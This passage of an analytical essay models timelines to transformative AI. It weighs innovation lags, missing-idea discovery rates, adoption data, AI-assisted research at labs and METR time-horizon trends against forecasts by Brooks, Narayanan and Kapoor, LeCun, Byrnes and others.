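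A shorter lag can even make the forecast later. If the forecaster had been 90 percent sure in 2017 that existing ideas would suffice, the chance of transformative AI within ten years would be 60 percent with a five-year lag but only 37 percent with a two-year lag. If existing ideas sufficed and the lag were two years, a 9.5-year wait would be so unlikely that even this forecaster should conclude that an idea is probably missing.

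### Which assumptions matter most

The next table gives the ten-year chance when one input changes and the others stay as they were.

| Changed input | 25-year lag | 5-year lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| 10% initial chance that existing ideas suffice | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% initial chance that existing ideas suffice | 29% | 60% | 37% |
| Missing idea found at 2% a year | 15% | 20% | 15% |
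| Missing idea found at 10% a year | 21% | 46% | 55% |

The forecast depends mainly on the initial view of existing ideas if the lag is long, but almost entirely on the rate of discovery if the lag is two years. Better evidence for short lags therefore makes it more important to know how often researchers have ideas of this size, which lag data don't measure.

The rates in the table are not extreme. Astral Codex Ten's 25 percent chance of an advance as big as the LLM within three years corresponds to a rate of 9.6 percent a year. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* points out that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs only about $200,000, so many more people can experiment. Leaving LLMs aside, the commenter thinks reasons like this justify at most about a 25 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years. That corresponds to a discovery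 rate of about 2.9 percent a year.

Both figures assume that one discovery would be enough. If researchers need two, and must make the first before they can look for the second, the ten-year chance is about 14 percent with a 25-year lag and 15 percent with a five-year lag. The lag then makes almost no difference, because two searches in a row, each with a 5 percent chance of success per year, take forty years on average.

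The forecast also depends on the date from which the lag is measured. Perhaps the last needed idea was training language models to reason at length, which reached customers with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, a little over two years ago. With even initial odds and a five-year lag, the probability that existing ideas suffice is then 39 percent instead of 13, and the ten-year chance rises from 32 percent to 48. A forecaster who thinks the 2017 ideas could not succeed without more compute should likewise measure the lag from when that compute became available.

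The forecast also depends on the exponential distribution, which always allows some chance of an early arrival. With a fixed lag of 25 years, transformative AI could not arrive before 2042, so its ten-year chance would be zero. With a fixed lag of five years, nine and a half years of waiting would rule out the 2017 ideas, and the ten-year chance would be 22 percent, the probability that somebody finds the missing idea by the end of 2031. Measured lags vary widely, so the exponential is closer to the evidence than a fixed lag, but it probably gives too much weight to arrival within a year or two of an idea.

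### Forecasts that depend on slow deployment

Brooks holds the plainest version of the long-lag position. A reader of his essay on time scales suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years for generative AI compared with fifty for the car. Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different".

His record is worth some attention because he committed to dates in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which he has reviewed every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up well and that he was slightly too optimistic overall. He predicted that the next widely accepted big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would be based on a paper already written. He did not know what it would be, but he counts LLMs and the transformer paper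 as fulfilling the prediction.

That success fits a short lag better than a long one. The predicted gap between the paper and general acceptance was five to ten years, and the actual gap was about six. Brooks also describes LLMs as sixty years in the making, counting from the artificial neurons of 1960. Each figure is reasonable for its starting point, but only the six-year figure estimates how long the field takes to use a newly published idea.

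Most of Brooks's dated predictions take the form "no earlier than", so a delay of any length satisfies them. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's sister company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. The prediction will be equally correct whether driverless taxis reach the fiftieth city in 2029 or 2049. A good record on such predictions is evidence that he was not too pessimistic, but it doesn't show how long the average lag is.

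Many of the predictions also concern machines that move around in the physical world. His claim that hardware takes longer to deploy than software is plausible, so robotaxis are a poor guide to how long it would take to deploy an AI system that works through existing computers. *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes his own contribution to the technology behind drones and mobile robots, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. This is a good example of a long lag, but it also comes mostly from robotics.

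Brooks's argument relies on more than deployment. He also expects several candidates for a new kind of neural computation to appear by 2036, but no clear winner. If he is right, no missing idea will be ready for development in the next ten years. In the two-case model, the ten-year chance of transformative AI is then close to zero even with a very short lag, unless existing ideas suffice.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, does not assume that an idea is missing. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay illustrate its stages with LLMs, an AI code editor built on them, individuals making simple apps with the editor and, finally, software personalised for each user. He stresses the gap between models and products, because testing a model doesn't establish that a product built on it is useful. According to a review in the law journal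 Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor regard most progress in generative AI so far as invention, with a little product development, and think widespread adoption is still distant.

This is the existing-ideas case with a long lag, and it is hard to refute by waiting. In the model, if the mean lag is 25 years, the wait since 2017 is only slight evidence against existing ideas. Somebody can therefore believe that current methods will eventually transform the economy and not be surprised by how little they have changed it so far. They disagree with people who expect rapid change mostly about the size of *m*.

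*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first. But it argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones, so slow adoption doesn't establish that AI is a normal technology. That is right, but the objection is about the kind of change, and a forecaster could accept it without changing the predicted date.

### Forecasts that depend on a missing idea

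LeCun, who now runs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks progress depends almost entirely on an idea that is still missing. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports. He wants AI to have a "world model", a system that predicts what will happen next from the present situation and an imagined action. With one, a machine could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing. LeCun thinks current systems choose actions without being able to predict the results, and that they won't learn to predict them from text alone.

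Yann LeCun said in April 2026 that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He expects the problem to be harder than people think, as it has been for seventy years.

The model's forecast for the next five years is similar even if lags are short. If existing ideas cannot lead to transformative AI, researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a missing idea, and the mean lag is five years, then the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years is only 8 percent. LeCun's near-term forecast therefore doesn't depend on AI ideas maturing slowly.

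LeCun's longer-term view is harder to fit into this forecast, because he already has a candidate for the last needed idea. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns an internal representation of a scene and predicts how that representation will change, instead of predicting each word or pixel. If JEPA is the last needed idea, the search ended in 2022 and only the lag remains. The chance of transformative AI within ten years would then be 86 percent with a five-year lag and 33 percent with a 25-year lag. LeCun's caution makes more sense if he expects JEPA to need further ideas or a long time to develop. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he expects the first uses of world models to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines.

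LeCun's end event also differs from transformative AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that general human-like intelligence is the wrong goal. It proposes systems that can learn to beat humans at any important task and also do things humans can't. A collection of specialised systems might change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, even if none of them resembled a person. In that case, LLMs could fail LeCun's test and still contribute to transformative AI.

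Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that LLMs will not become transformative AI but expects their replacement to mature very fast. In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away. Once it is clearly relevant to general AI, he expects it to become superintelligence within two years, and perhaps immediately. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks this step might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

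Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has changed little since early humans, yet it was enough to invent farming, science and rockets, and the plan for it has to fit in a fairly small genome. He infers that a fairly simple learning method exists that nobody has yet discovered. He guesses that it could train a human-level system on a single consumer graphics card, so its developers would not have to wait for larger data centres.

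He also thinks the steps up to human level are the hard ones. LLMs get much of their ability by imitating human writing, which improves them quickly but gives them no obvious way to go beyond what humans know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work on such programs went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and they needed little more to get well past it. He concludes that anything that could block superintelligence would already have kept the system from doing useful intellectual work.

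These zero to two years start when people can see that the new paradigm matters, so they are not an innovation lag in the sense used here. Byrnes expects the paradigm to spend some time before that as an obscure research topic with only small demonstrations, as backpropagation did for years. If the idea's first working demonstration comes ten years before anyone outside the field notices it, its lag is ten to twelve years. The forecast is the same either way, because Byrnes includes the obscure period in his five to 25 years, but the zero to two years can't be compared with the lags in historical datasets.

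Byrnes's figures fit the missing-idea case well. A discovery rate of 5 percent a year gives a median wait of 14 years, close to the middle of his range. If the new paradigm were equally likely to become plainly relevant at any time in that range and then took one more year to mature, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2036 would be about 28 percent. That is close to the model's 32 percent, even though Byrnes gives existing ideas no chance of being enough.

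Commenters on the post disputed both halves of the forecast. One argued that people expect general AI soon only because LLMs have done so well, and that if LLMs turn out to be a dead end, there is little reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years, since neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's method for a long time. Another noted that several designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests a shared bottleneck that a cleverer design might not remove. A third replied that the bottleneck could come from what all these designs have in common. We know from the brain that some other method is possible, but not when it will be found or whether it will run well on today's chips.

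### From launch to economic change

Byrnes and Narayanan disagree most sharply about what happens after a capable system exists. In the usual account, companies have to adapt a model to each job. To have AI run a restaurant, developers might collect records from successful restaurants and train a model on them. Byrnes expects future AI to need no such project, because it would learn the job as a new manager does. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without any change to the design of their brains. If AI could do the same, much of the historical delay between a product's introduction and its widespread use would disappear.

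Current systems have not removed that delay. According to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 22 percent of US firms use AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. At that pace, the share would take another eight years to reach 70 percent, the level Epoch AI used for household technologies. This estimate is rough because adoption often speeds up before it levels off. "Use" can also mean anything from one employee's chatbot to a redesigned business.

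McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion are deploying AI agents at scale, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. Firms often pay for new software and training before they see the benefit, so the unchanged share doesn't rule out later gains.

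Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was only one of the limits on how much useful software people produced.

Employment also shows signs of change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a real economic effect, but far smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

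A forecaster can add this delay to the model by treating the five-year lag as ending when a system capable of transforming the economy exists, then adding the time the transformation takes. If that takes exactly ten more years, the date by which there is a 32 percent chance moves from the end of 2036 to the end of 2046. Brooks's fifty years would move it to 2086. Shortening the lag between a paper and a product by a few years changes the forecast little compared with delays this long.

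In this version, if economic change takes ten years even after a capable system appears, its absence by 2026 is not evidence against existing ideas. The relevant evidence is whether a capable system exists, and people disagree about how close current systems are.

### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies can use a model for their own research before selling it, which avoids most of the adoption lag. AI that helps researchers look for new ideas could also raise the rate of discovery in the forecast, and AI that writes code and runs experiments could shorten the time each idea takes to mature.

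The companies report rapid growth in such use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

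These figures come from companies with an interest in them, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent. They also measure how much AI contributes to research, not how much it speeds research up. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI removes 80 percent of that half, research goes only about 1.7 times as fast. If discovery sped up by the same factor, its rate would rise from 5 percent a year to about 8, and the ten-year chance with a five-year lag would rise from 32 percent to 42. Doubling the original 5 percent rate would raise that chance to 46 percent.

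People still do important parts of the work. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a limit, but they are a reason to doubt that producing experiments faster means producing good ideas faster.

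Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will weaken the feedback from better models to better research. As a company applies more agents and compute to a problem, a larger share of the effort is lost or repeated, so progress may be closer to linear than exponential. Byrnes is also sceptical and expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm only in the way other research software does, but he thinks his forecast would hold even if LLMs found it on their own.

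If he is right about superintelligence, it may appear before any public release, while developers are still testing the new system. Adoption by firms would then provide no warning. A new system might still need long training runs or safety checks, but market lags would be the wrong data for estimating those delays.

### How much weight lags deserve beside direct measures

The two-case model counts the years since 2017 only as years in which transformative AI did not arrive, so it ignores how much AI improved during them. Direct measures of ability can capture some of that improvement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later estimated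 it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. Other estimates from 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in about May 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028. If it doubled every 196 days, it would reach a working year in late 2029.

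These dates are extrapolations and have the same weakness as a fitted lag curve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is least certain where a forecaster wants to extend it. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, and an agent that completes a task half the time is far from dependable enough to replace a worker. In February 2026 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology announced a paper on this gap between AI agents' capability and their reliability.

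Even so, horizons bear more directly than lags on whether existing ideas suffice. Suppose the progress since 2017 is three times as likely if existing ideas suffice as if one is missing. With a five-year lag, that evidence raises the chance that existing ideas suffice from 13 percent to 31 percent, and the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 32 percent to 43 percent. With a 25-year lag, it raises the ten-year chance only from 18 percent to 25 percent. With the five-year lag, the evidence would have to be 6.7 times as likely, instead of three, to restore even odds that existing ideas suffice.

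Whether the factor should be as large as three depends on what people who expect a missing idea would have predicted. LeCun and Byrnes both allow that LLMs can do a great deal that falls short of human-like intelligence, so better scores on software tasks don't refute them. Byrnes suggests the harder test of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If an LLM-based system did this, it would be much stronger evidence against a missing idea than another doubling of the time horizon. A long stall despite growing compute would be evidence for a missing idea.

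Lag data are more useful for estimating what follows a discovery. METR's time-horizon trend can't measure this because all its models come from the present paradigm. If that trend continues, a forecaster has little use for the average lag of a twentieth-century invention. If it stalls, the forecast depends on how fast researchers find a replacement for the present paradigm and how long the replacement takes to mature.

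Current forecasts differ widely. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the first general AI system was October 2032. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its expert panel gave a median 80 percent chance that most of its members would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

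Some of the difference comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The model can come close to either date. An 80 percent chance of arrival by 2100 with a median of 2050 implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. With the original inputs, the model gives 42 percent by the end of 2050 if the lag is 25 years and 65 percent if it is five. The model would match Metaculus if existing ideas were certain to suffice and the mean lag were about eight years. None of these forecasters published such inputs, so the matches are not evidence of how they reasoned. But with even odds that existing ideas sufficed in 2017 and a discovery rate of 5 percent a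 year, even a lag of zero would give only about a 25 percent chance of arrival by October 2032, so shorter lags alone cannot turn the slower forecast into the faster one.
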